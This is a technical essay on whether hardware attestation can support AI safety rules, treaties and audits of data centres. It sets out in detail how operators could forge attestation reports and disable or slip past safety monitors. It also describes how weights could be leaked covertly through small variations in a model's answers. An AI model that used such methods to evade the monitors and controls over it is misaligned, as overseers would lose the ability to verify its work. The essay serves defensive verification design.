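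*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* is an individual draft, not an adopted IETF standard, but several companies have confirmed the flaw it describes in their own products. The researchers first told a vendor in October 2025. Cocos AI published an advisory in March 2026, and the main vulnerability entry, CVE-2026-33697, followed three days later, rated 7.5 out of 10 for severity. Edgeless Systems published an advisory in July, and Privasys published several in September and abandoned intra-handshake attestation the next day.

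SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* identifies Meta's affected product as Private Processing for WhatsApp, one of the private AI services that Gloria Z would have regulators build on. Trail of Bits used no formal methods in its earlier audit of the design. In September, Sardar and colleagues still listed both Meta's system and Contrast as vulnerable. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks. (CVE-2026-100835)* (2026), dated 27 September, limits the problem to versions before 1.16.0, so Contrast users can check their version to see whether it is affected.

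The September draft compares the attested TLS flaw's severity score of 7.5 with Fabricked's 5.9 and concludes that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. The scores are poor evidence for that, because attacks that need administrator rights are scored lower. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, replies that the flaw affects one way of attaching a report to a connection, not the hardware. He works for Anjuna, which sells a competing design, but he is right about where the flaw is.

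### Moving the report after the handshake

A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on a secret number without ever sending it. With tiny numbers, the auditor picks a secret 6 and the server picks a secret 15. Each raises 5 to the power of its secret, sends the remainder after division by 23, and applies its own secret to what it receives:

auditor sends 5⁶ mod 23 = 8

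server sends 5¹⁵ mod 23 = 19

auditor computes 19⁶ mod 23 = 2

server computes 8¹⁵ mod 23 = 2

Both now have the number 2. If the numbers were realistically large, an eavesdropper with only the 8 and the 19 could not work it out. TLS derives its encryption keys from the shared number and a running hash of the handshake messages.

The safest design would tie the report to the key that encrypts the actual data. Sardar and colleagues doubt that a report sent during the handshake can do this, probably because the key depends on the earlier messages, including the one that carries the report. The report would therefore have to contain a value computed from itself. A report sent after the handshake avoids the problem because the key already exists.

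The IETF has a working group on attested connections called SEAT, which Sardar (2026) says is the first in the IETF's history whose charter includes formal analysis. One vulnerable draft was withdrawn in July 2026. A successor still sends a report during the handshake but adds more afterwards. Sardar and colleagues say the later reports may stop relays but would make the earlier one pointless. They know of no attack on attestation after the handshake, but they are promoting a proposal of that kind themselves, and its formal analysis is not finished, according to Sardar's talk *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*.

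Some developers have instead strengthened the handshake method. Oina and Miladinovic write in *Beyond the Identity Crisis* that Cocos AI now ties its report to the particular session and not just to the server's public key. A correct design can still be implemented carelessly. In August, Cocos AI disclosed that its verifier could accept an AMD report with the caller's data empty or missing, which removes the binding.

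TLSLatch, the system in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, puts a hash of the server's public handshake number (19 in the example) into the report. If the operator substitutes its own number, the hash doesn't match. If the operator passes on the 19, it can't compute the shared secret, 2, so it can't read the connection. TLSLatch attests only numbers that belong to a live connection inside the virtual machine, and existing server programs need no changes. But Sardar and colleagues argue that a binding must include a shared secret, and TLSLatch's binding uses only public values. An auditor should want an independent formal analysis before relying on it.

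Even with a perfect binding, the operator could still send the auditor to the compliant server and the public to the others. To catch that, the auditor can pose as ordinary users. The monitor would record a hash of every request and answer, and the auditor would check that its own test requests and the answers it received appear in the logs. If the operator handles 1% of requests on unapproved servers, the chance that 300 test requests all miss them is

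0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The auditor would therefore have about a 95% chance of sending at least one request to an unapproved server. The operator might copy that request to a compliant server to create a log entry, but the two servers would probably give different answers, so the hashes wouldn't match. The test works only if the operator can't recognise the auditor's requests, and it can't detect computing that never handles public requests, such as a secret training run.

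### The processor vouches for the GPU

Most AI computation happens on GPUs, and an Nvidia H100 signs its own report with a key that Nvidia certifies. The report covers the GPU's firmware and settings, including whether confidential computing mode is on. It doesn't identify the model or the monitor, because those start in the confidential virtual machine on the main processor. The virtual machine requests and checks the GPU's report, sets up an encrypted channel to the GPU and sends it the work to run, so the auditor learns what the GPU is doing only through the processor's report.

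Chuang and colleagues attacked this dependence with the Intel keys they had stolen through the memory bus. They targeted dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running applications in TDX. They forged the processor's report and presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, without breaking the GPU or its signing key. Two applications, one for hosting programming notebooks and one a front end for a language model, passed Nvidia's attestation while running with no TEE protection.

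In the data centre, a single GPU server with the right settings could supply genuine Nvidia reports while the operator used the other GPUs for whatever it liked. An approved program can at least tie the two reports together by putting this value in the processor's report:

caller's data = Hash(nonce ‖ public key ‖ GPU report)

If the processor's report is true, the approved program did check that GPU, so the operator can't combine a processor report from one server with a GPU report from another. But an operator with a stolen processor key can compute the same hash and sign it, so a joint report is only as trustworthy as the processor's key.

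Including the processor's identity in the GPU's own report wouldn't help much, because the GPU would have to check that identity by verifying the processor's attestation, and a forged one would pass. The flexHEG design avoids this problem because its guarantee processor sees the AI chip's traffic directly.

With today's hardware, the auditor can record which GPUs belong in which server and refuse any other pairing. The auditor should also list every GPU, since a virtual machine that uses four of a server's eight GPUs can produce a true report that covers only those four. The list would expose a GPU from another building, but not an operator who has a processor's key and runs unapproved work on the server's own GPUs.

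### Connecting a chip to a building

Some blockchain projects already check that a server is in a known cloud building, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a related check that ties a machine to a known organisation. A diverted connection would then be harmless, because it could reach only machines that nobody can physically attack. The proposal is also meant to counter relays. But it relies on trusting the organisation, which is the suspect in the data centre example.

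An endorsement from the auditor would be more useful. Sardar and colleagues report that participants in the IETF discussion asked how a verifier would obtain the legitimate chip identifiers. If inspectors can enter a building, they could enrol its chips by hand. An inspector would start each server from their own storage device, send it a nonce, and record the chip identifier and certificate in the reply.

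Even then, the server might relay the nonce to another machine, so the inspector should disconnect the server's network cables first. If the operator has already extracted a signing key, a small computer hidden in the case could answer in the server's place. Enrolment should therefore begin when the chips arrive, as should independent custody.

The landmark method can't replace the visit, because a chip needs time to sign its reply. If that time varies by one millisecond, which is an assumption, the uncertainty in distance is

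300,000 km per second × 0.001 seconds ÷ 2 = 150 km

That may be good enough for an export control, but the auditor needs to know which building the chip is in, and two data centres in the same city would look identical.

### What happens after launch

*SoK* (2025), a survey of trust in confidential virtual machines, says that attestation covers a workload's initial state. Suppose the approved program starts correctly on Monday, and on Tuesday the operator sends it a specially written request that exploits a bug and disables the monitor. When the auditor asks for a new report on Wednesday, the chip copies in Monday's measurement. The report is accurate about how the program started but doesn't show that the monitor has been disabled.

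Requesting reports more often doesn't help, but the auditor could require a nightly restart, which would return the program to its approved state and limit each intrusion to a day. The operator could repeat the exploit after each restart, so the auditor also needs a way to replace a faulty image quickly.

The report can cover some later events if the approved program records them. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, built a small version of this. He computed a hash of an AI agent's recorded outcome together with a fresh nonce and had a security chip sign it along with measurements of the platform, including one for the model. He then tried four cases:

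| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct model and a fresh nonce | Accepted |
| A different model measurement | Signature valid, but the measurement did not match |
| An old signed statement with a new nonce | Rejected as stale |
| A changed outcome attached to a valid statement | Rejected |

Sokolov ran the experiment on a software imitation of a security chip, with an invented record and a stand-in for the model. The experiment shows that the checks work together, but it doesn't show that real hardware would withstand an attack by its operator. In the data centre, the monitor could add a hash of its log to a report every hour, so that the operator couldn't rewrite the log afterwards. But if the operator had already taken over the monitor, the log might be false from the start.

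### A correct program and a safe one

A matching measurement doesn't show that a program is safe. The program's input may also be wrong, as Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. If a program fetches a weather report, a trusted computer can confirm which website the report came from, but not whether the report is accurate.

The monitor has both problems. One of its rules might miss dangerous requests that are phrased unusually. It might also download its list of forbidden topics, and a report could then confirm that the list came from the approved address even if someone had emptied it. Software outside the virtual machine could also disguise requests so that the monitor doesn't recognise them but the model can still interpret them.

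To find such faults before approving an image, the auditor should pay an independent team to try to get forbidden requests past the monitor in that exact image. The list of topics should be inside the measured image, or at least carry the auditor's signature and a version number.

The auditor might also rerun some logged requests on its own copy and compare the answers. Sokolov explains why this is harder than it sounds. Language models usually choose words partly at random, so the auditor would need the sampling settings and the state of the random number generator. Even then the results can differ, because computers round numbers and parallel processors may add them in a different order. With four significant digits:

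(1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 1000 + 0.4 = 1000

1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 1000 + 0.8 = 1001

A small difference can change which word the model picks, and every later word may then change too, so an auditor who treats every mismatch as cheating will accuse honest operators.

A report also doesn't show who authorised an action, so an AI agent on a perfectly attested server may still be doing something that nobody permitted. Sardar and colleagues make this point about AI agents and recommend treating a successful attestation as "one input into governance".

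Broader attestation could narrow some of the gaps. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, wants providers to offer attestation of everything a user has to trust, which on AMD would include the boot firmware.

### Machines that never report

An undeclared server sends no report, so the auditor has to look for it in other ways. Ansari considers cloud companies' billing and usage records the most readily available source, but they don't cover machines a company owns rather than rents. Software can also recognise AI training from its patterns of power and network use. In one set of tests across ten model designs, such software was right 95% of the time, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

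The error rate matters because illicit training should be rare. If such software wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary workloads, an auditor who examined 1,000 of them would have about

1,000 × 0.05 = 50 false alarms

That could be more than the inspectors can follow up. Ansari found no published false-positive rate for detecting training from power use, so the real figure is unknown.

Power records are better at finding whole buildings than a few extra GPUs. Training the BLOOM model drew about 150 kilowatts on average. If a GPU and its cooling need one kilowatt, a secret site with 10,000 GPUs would draw 10 megawatts. Ansari notes that infrared images can also reveal undeclared data centres by their heat. But if the operator hid 100 extra GPUs in a building that already had 10,000, consumption would rise by only 1%, which a warm week could easily mask.

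Meters on individual racks would help more, since a server the operator declares idle shouldn't draw full power. To look for undeclared chips, the auditor can compare sales records with what it finds. Every chip the manufacturer delivered should be on the enrolment list, in a sealed store, sold to a known buyer or destroyed. Inspectors also need to walk through the building and count the chips. Smuggled chips won't appear in the operator's purchase records, so a count that matches the paperwork doesn't rule them out.

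### A manufacturer that certifies a false chip

Sokolov writes that hardware attestation moves the need for trust rather than removing it, because someone still has to trust the vendor and the verifier. Sardar and colleagues quote a spokesperson for Germany's cybersecurity agency, who likewise said that confidential computing alone "cannot satisfy the requirements for digital sovereignty".

The danger depends on which countries the manufacturer and the data centre are in. Suppose a treaty limits AI training in two rival countries, A and B, and the only manufacturer is in A. Inspectors from B checking a data centre in A must consider that A's government might order the manufacturer to certify a key held on an ordinary computer. The manufacturer has no reason to help an operator in B cheat inspectors from A, but B might fear that its chips contain a way for A to spy on B's data centres or switch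 the chips off.

Inspectors could use the enrolment list to catch the crudest fraud, a certificate for a chip that doesn't exist. The manufacturer could instead issue a second certificate for a real chip's identifier with a different key. If the inspectors kept the original certificate, they would see two keys for the same chip and firmware version. On AMD chips, they would have to record, under supervision, the new key that comes with each firmware update.

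Manufacturers could also enter every certificate in a public log that nobody can secretly edit, as certificate authorities already do for websites. Inspectors would refuse any certificate missing from the log, so a manufacturer couldn't show them a false certificate without also making it public.

None of these checks works if the manufacturer keeps a copy of a chip's root seed. The manufacturer could use it to compute the chip's real signing key and give that key to the operator, and the certificate would be authentic. Inspecting a few chips afterwards couldn't show whether someone had kept copies, so if country B couldn't watch the factory create the secrets, it could insist on chips that generate their own and never export them.

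The rivals could also require two signatures on every claim, one from a chip made in each country. Each chip would have to observe the work independently, because a second chip that only signed the first chip's report would add nothing. A false report would then require the help of both manufacturers or a successful attack on both chips. The flexHEG proposal's open design would make this easier, since each country could build its own guarantee processor and inspect the other's plans. The countries would still have to check that the finished chips match the plans by taking apart a random sample.

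## How to decide whether a safety rule can rest on attestation

The value of an attestation report depends on who relies on it and who might cheat. The same server with the same firmware can give a hospital good evidence and an arms inspector almost none. An auditor or rule-maker can find out where they stand in seven steps:

1. State the claim precisely enough that it could turn out to be false, including which machines and dates it covers.
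2. Name the party that gains if the claim is false. Write down that party's access to the software, the building, the supply chain and the manufacturer.
3. List the forgeries that work on the exact chip and firmware in use.
4. Price each forgery for one machine, and for as many machines as the cheat would need.
5. Ask whether cheating would leave evidence, and whether the verifier can cancel a chip's identity after a theft.
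6. Choose further checks to cover what is still open.
7. Accept the reports, accept them with conditions, or refuse them, and record which new facts would change the decision.

### What cheating costs on 10,000 servers

Suppose the data centre has 10,000 servers with eight GPUs each. The servers use current Intel processors with TDX and DDR5 memory, and the operator has installed every update. The claim is that from January to March, every server ran only the approved inference program with the monitor on. The operator would gain from a false report, and it controls the building, the hypervisor and the boot firmware.

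The auditor has a list of every processor. Without one, the operator could answer every challenge from a single compliant server at no cost, so there would be no cost of evading the rule to estimate.

On these machines, the operator could use DDRop to falsify a measurement or TEE.fail to steal a key. The operator might also know of an unreported flaw. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security hardware, so the auditor should assume that unreported flaws remain.

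The table also includes the software attack on AMD's Milan processors for comparison. It uses assumed costs of $100 per technician visit and $20 per hour of lost server time.

| Attack | One false server | 100 false servers | 10,000 false servers | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDRop (Intel TDX) | $259 | $25,900 | $2.6 million | A circuit board in each server |
| TEE.fail (Intel TDX) | $1,100 | $11,000 | $1 million | Nothing, once the operator removes the probe |
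| MilanLaunchy with BadFuse (AMD Milan) | $430 | $43,000 | $4.3 million | A changed root seed, if the attacker worked bit by bit |
| An unreported software flaw | Almost nothing after discovery | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Probably nothing |

These sums are small compared with the price of the hardware. Baker and colleagues use a figure of $30,000 for an Nvidia H100, so the GPUs alone would cost

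10,000 × 8 × $30,000 = $2.4 billion

Fitting a DDRop board to every server would add about 0.1% to that.

The last row of the table leaves out the cost of finding the flaw, which the attacker pays only once:

total cost = cost of finding the attack + number of servers × cost of repeating it

Suppose a new software flaw costs $500,000 to find and almost nothing to exploit repeatedly. An operator that uses it to forge attestation on 100 servers spends $5,000 per server, while one that does so on 10,000 servers spends $50 per server. An operator cheating on a small scale would choose the published circuit-board attack instead. A state could use the same software flaw in all its data centres.

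Once someone publishes an attack, others no longer have to discover it themselves. Shen and Qin had to start from AMD security bulletins with little usable technical detail, but anyone can now download their code. An attacker might also buy a flaw. According to Baker and colleagues, even companies that pay for reports of flaws rarely offer more than $100,000 for a critical one in hardware, which a dishonest operator could easily outbid. An auditor should therefore assume that a published attack takes no effort to discover, and should not rely on the effort or expense of finding a flaw to deter a state.

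An operator can use a stolen key to imitate only one chip, so if the auditor has a complete list, the operator must steal a key from every server it wants to misreport. A design flaw affects every chip of the model, and the operator can exploit it on all of them as soon as it knows how.

### What random inspection adds

Inspectors can open a random sample of servers and look for added hardware. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give a formula for sampling a data centre's traffic records that works equally well for servers. If the operator has altered a fraction *p* of them and inspectors open *k*, then

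chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With 1% of the servers altered, 300 inspections give

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If 5% of the servers have been altered, 59 inspections are enough to detect it. The size of the fleet hardly matters, so a data centre with 100,000 servers would also need about 300 inspections to detect alterations to 1% of them.

The auditor still has to decide which percentage is worth detecting, which depends on what the altered servers could do. The table uses the proposed treaty threshold of 10²⁴ operations and assumes that each GPU performs a constant 10¹⁵ operations per second, so real training would take longer.

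| Share of servers altered | Number of servers | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Inspections for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 3 days | 59 |
| 1% | 100 | 14 days | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 145 days | About 3,000 |

An operator with patience can therefore use fewer servers and make the inspectors' work ten times harder.

These figures assume that the auditor picks servers at random from a complete list, that the operator can't remove a board before inspectors reach it, and that inspectors always recognise tampering. If inspectors notice only half of the altered servers they open, detecting tampering that affects 1% of servers takes about 600 inspections instead of 300. The auditor can measure the inspectors' detection rate by having a separate team secretly fit boards to some servers and counting how many the inspectors find.

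Timing can weaken inspections further. Suppose inspectors spread 300 visits evenly over a year, and the operator alters 100 servers for only two weeks. About 12 visits would fall in those two weeks:

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.11

The chance of catching the operator drops from 95% to 11%. A numbered seal on each case solves this, because a broken seal stays broken after the board is gone. It also reveals that someone opened a server to steal a key, which leaves no other trace. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes a similar point about chips, that checking them for tampering is easy if they are tamper-evident to begin with. But seals don't reveal software attacks or anything the operator did before the auditor attached them.

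### Cancelling a stolen identity

If the auditor learns that someone has stolen a chip's key, it has to stop accepting reports signed with that key. Manufacturers publish revocation information for this purpose. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS* (2025) describes a revocation list that verifiers can download from the same server as the certificates. Anjuna's *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment* explains that each processor family has a separate list and that a verifier without internet access needs its own copy. An auditor working offline should set a maximum age for that copy, because a verifier using an old one would still accept certificates that AMD has revoked since the download.

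*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's confidential computing, describes a chain of five certificates for each GPU. Before requesting the GPU's report, Nvidia's verifier checks with an online Nvidia service whether each certificate is still valid. The data centre's operator controls the network and could block those queries, so the approved program should not use a GPU if no answer arrives.

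The auditor also needs its own list of refused chips, since the manufacturer may never hear of a theft. Asad and colleagues note that an AMD chip's fused secret yields its key for every firmware version, so revoking a single certificate may not be enough. If a root seed is stolen, the auditor should refuse every report with that chip's identifier, whatever firmware version the report shows.

Whether a refused chip can be repaired depends on where it stores its root secret. *T-Edge* (2024), which proposes a design for trusted computing on devices outside data centres, explains that if the secret is in fuses and the designers left none spare, the chip can never get a new secret. If the secret is in battery-powered memory, the manufacturer's provisioning service can erase it and write a replacement, possibly over the network. This is an advantage for attestation, but the chip loses its identity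 if the battery fails.

After one theft, the auditor can remove one processor from its list and keep accepting reports from the other 9,999 servers. A permanent flaw in the processor model would disqualify all 10,000 at once. The operator would press for an exemption, and the regulator might find it hard to refuse if the alternative were closing the data centre. The rule should therefore state in advance what happens then, including how long the operator has to replace the processors and which other checks apply until then. Buying servers from two manufacturers would also limit the damage. Replacing the AI chips themselves could be extremely expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

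Revoking a firmware version also invalidates results already signed under it. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a system in which programs inside TEEs build proprietary software, test it and sign the results, so that outsiders can rely on the verdict without seeing the software. If the manufacturer later revokes the firmware version a TEE was running when it signed, the verdict no longer passes verification, and someone has to repeat both the build and the audit. If the build is reproducible, the new copy has the same measurement and the operator can leave the software running. Otherwise the operator has to install the new copy on every server.

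All of this is tedious, and Gloria Z warns that organisations under pressure neglect updates and ignore revocations. She writes that an attacker should look for this complacency first. An auditor can test for it by sending its own verification system a report from a chip on the refused list and checking that the system rejects it.

### Checks that do not need a trusted chip

Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence about AI computing, and only one relies on security features inside the AI chips. The others are network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work. The paper draws on 18 expert interviews, but it is a working paper without formal peer review, and many of the devices it describes do not exist yet.

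The auditor could rerun some of the operator's declared work on a separate cluster, which Baker and colleagues suggest both sides should guard. The auditor would supply and secure the computers so that it can trust the results, while the operator would control what leaves the room so that its model weights stay secret. During training, for example, the operator could save the weights at intervals, and the auditor could repeat a few randomly chosen stretches to check whether each leads from one saved copy to the next. A dishonest operator might invent saved copies that pass this test, so the auditor would need further tests for fakes.

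Rounding differences make such comparisons harder, but the problem seems to be shrinking. Cankaya and colleagues report that AI models already give bit-for-bit identical answers when the hardware, software and grouping of requests are the same. They also note that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software in 2026 that keeps results identical when the grouping changes, supposedly with little loss of speed.

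To find undeclared work, which rerunning declared work doesn't reveal, the auditor can compare the data centre's total activity with its declarations. Baker and colleagues expect hidden work to make the declared jobs look unnecessarily slow, or to make the chips use more power than those jobs need. A sensor on every chip would give the smallest error, while a sensor on each rack would be cheaper but less precise. Baker and colleagues consider this method most suitable where a small amount of undeclared computing is tolerable. It would probably miss the 0.1% in the inspection example.

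Cankaya and colleagues propose recording all data that enters or leaves the data centre. A device on the centre's external connections hashes the data that passes through. The auditor receives only the hashes, while the operator stores the data. Later the auditor picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to give the matching data to a secure facility that checks it against the declared work.

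Neither side has to trust the other's equipment. A glass splitter, which contains no electronics, sends the operator a copy of the light that carries the hashes to the auditor, so the operator can confirm that nothing else is leaving with them. Some fields in network messages have to be random for security, and whoever chose their values could hide a message in them. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two so that neither side can choose the result alone. For example, if one side commits to 0110 and the other to 1010, the device writes 1 wherever the digits differ and 0 wherever they match, which gives 1100.

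The design is untested, and its authors identify a large leak. An operator could hide information in the model's answers by exploiting the small variations that a rerun has to tolerate. They estimate this at 0.1 bits for each token, a word or part of a word. At their assumed speed of 2,000 tokens per second for each GPU, the data centre could leak

80,000 GPUs × 2,000 × 0.1 = 16 million bits per second

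In the worst case, where every GPU is answering users and the operator controls every answer, a stolen or secretly trained model of one terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits) would take about six days to get out. Making the answers exactly repeatable would prevent most of the leak. The device doesn't stop a secret training run inside the building, only the removal of its results, and it works only if data has no other way out, such as a hidden radio.

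People are the easiest source of evidence to start using. Baker and colleagues recommend letting employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence, meet inspectors regularly in person and earn rewards for reporting violations. How well this works depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are to their employer. Fitting boards to 100 servers probably involves technicians, purchasing staff and guards, but one administrator could exploit a software flaw alone. Whistleblowing therefore protects better against physical attacks than software attacks.

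### Three verdicts

**A cloud tenant checking a reputable host** can accept attestation. The hospital wants to verify that nobody at the host can read its patient records. The likely adversary is an intruder in the host's network or an administrator who can't reach the racks. Current firmware blocks the published software attacks, and the host has far more to lose than to gain by tapping one customer's memory. The hospital should still refuse Milan processors, because an administrator who controls the host's software could extract a root seed without entering the building. It should also keep data elsewhere if a leak would be catastrophic, because discovering the theft later wouldn't make the copied records secret again.

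**A regulator checking a domestic laboratory**, as in the case of the 10,000 servers, can accept attestation with conditions. The laboratory has every kind of access, but it is subject to the regulator's law, and its employees may report violations. Ansari considers attestation one of the mechanisms best suited to domestic regulation, along with cloud providers' records and identity checks on customers.

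Cheating should leave the company worse off on average, which requires

cost of the attack + chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

Suppose cheating would earn the laboratory $50 million. The attack costs so little that the regulator can ignore it. With sealed servers and a 95% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed

$50 million ÷ 0.95 ≈ $53 million

With the 11% chance from the example without seals, it has to exceed

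$50 million ÷ 0.11 ≈ $455 million

Many companies could not pay that fine, and courts might hesitate to impose it, so spending on seals and inspections makes a credible fine possible. But a fine can't undo a disaster, so if a breach could kill many people, the regulator should demand a high chance of detection however large the penalty, or block the work until it has checked.

The laboratory may already have extracted keys from servers it owned before the rule took effect, and no firmware update would reveal whether it had. The regulator could require the laboratory to install new processors, delivered under seal, in those servers. The laboratory could keep the GPUs, which cost far more than the processors. Until the new processors are installed, the regulator should treat reports from the old ones as the laboratory's own statements.

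**A treaty partner checking a rival state** should not base the agreement on today's attestation. The rival has the resources to find flaws for itself, practise attacks on identical machines and pressure a manufacturer in its territory. Ansari considers a back door inserted during design, packaging or production the most serious threat from states, because it affects every chip in the production run. Random inspection is a poor defence against this, because inspectors who compare servers will see no difference if every server has the same back door.

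The treaty would have to rely on chip counts, network taps, power measurements, reruns of work and each country's own intelligence. Attestation could still supplement these, because a report that fails verification gives inspectors a reason to ask questions. A report that passes should not reduce the number of inspections. Ansari advises governments to fund research into undeveloped mechanisms instead of passing laws that depend on them as if they already existed.

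This conclusion could change if both countries could test and inspect hardware like flexHEG. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, tampering with the enclosure erases its signing key and can also blow fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. The circuit that detects tampering is separate from the processor that runs the rules, so nobody can trigger it remotely.

The three cases need different combinations of safeguards:

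| Safeguard | Tenant and reputable host | Regulator and domestic laboratory | Treaty partner and rival state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version policy | Current minimums, checked at every connection | The same, with a 30-day deadline for new firmware and an archive of old reports | The same, but it counts for little |
| Fuses | No Milan processors | No Milan processors, and minimum-version fuses set before delivery where the chip has them | Write-protected secrets that each chip generates for itself |
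| Enclosure | The host's guarded buildings | Numbered seals and the regulator's own cameras from the day of delivery | An enclosure that erases its keys, tested by both countries |
| Inspection | The host's independent security audits | About 300 random servers every quarter, without warning | A count of every chip, and a random sample taken apart |
| Network monitoring | A report tied to the tenant's connection | Disguised test requests and power meters on racks | Taps on every outside line, with samples of work rerun |
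| Penalty | Damages under the contract | Fines scaled to the chance of detection, and rewards for whistleblowers | Sanctions, or suspension of the other side's obligations |

The treaty partner also needs a plan for unclear evidence, such as an unexplained rise in power use, which doesn't prove a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly burdensome responses, starting with a request for an explanation. The partner could then investigate one site, demand more intrusive checks there, or ask for a temporary pause. If the treaty sets out these steps beforehand, inspectors can act on a suspicion without accusing the other country of breaking the agreement.

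### Is imperfect attestation worthless, or is a higher cost enough?

Attestation reports can be useful even though an operator with physical access can forge them on current servers. Gloria Z describes people who dismiss TEEs for AI governance because of their many problems, and who think they can't possibly work under a treaty. But with attestation, a chip list and seals, the laboratory has to open 100 cases to run a different program on 100 servers, and inspectors can discover this or employees can report it. Without attestation, it would only have to change a line in its records. A regulator can also punish a broken seal without first proving what the server was running.

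The objection holds in some configurations. If the auditor accepts any genuine chip, one stolen key is enough to forge reports for every chip in the building. If an operator can exploit an unreported software flaw, it can forge reports without breaking any seals. Reports that anyone can forge without trace may do harm, because inspectors who trust them will look less closely. The auditor should therefore never relax another check because of a report that the operator could have forged undetected.

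The opposite argument is that attestation only needs to make cheating expensive. Ansari argues that for companies and smaller groups, getting around the hardware should cost more than complying. That standard is reasonable, but current servers don't meet it through hardware alone, because falsifying attestation for 100 servers with $24 million worth of GPUs costs about $26,000. Nearly all the deterrence has to come from the chance of detection and the penalty, and neither has much effect on a state that expects a decisive military advantage.

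The hardware cost can also fall suddenly. The publication of DDRop in September 2026 cut the cost of the parts needed to falsify a measurement on an up-to-date TDX server to $159. A regulator that relies on cost should repeat the calculation whenever researchers publish a cheaper attack.
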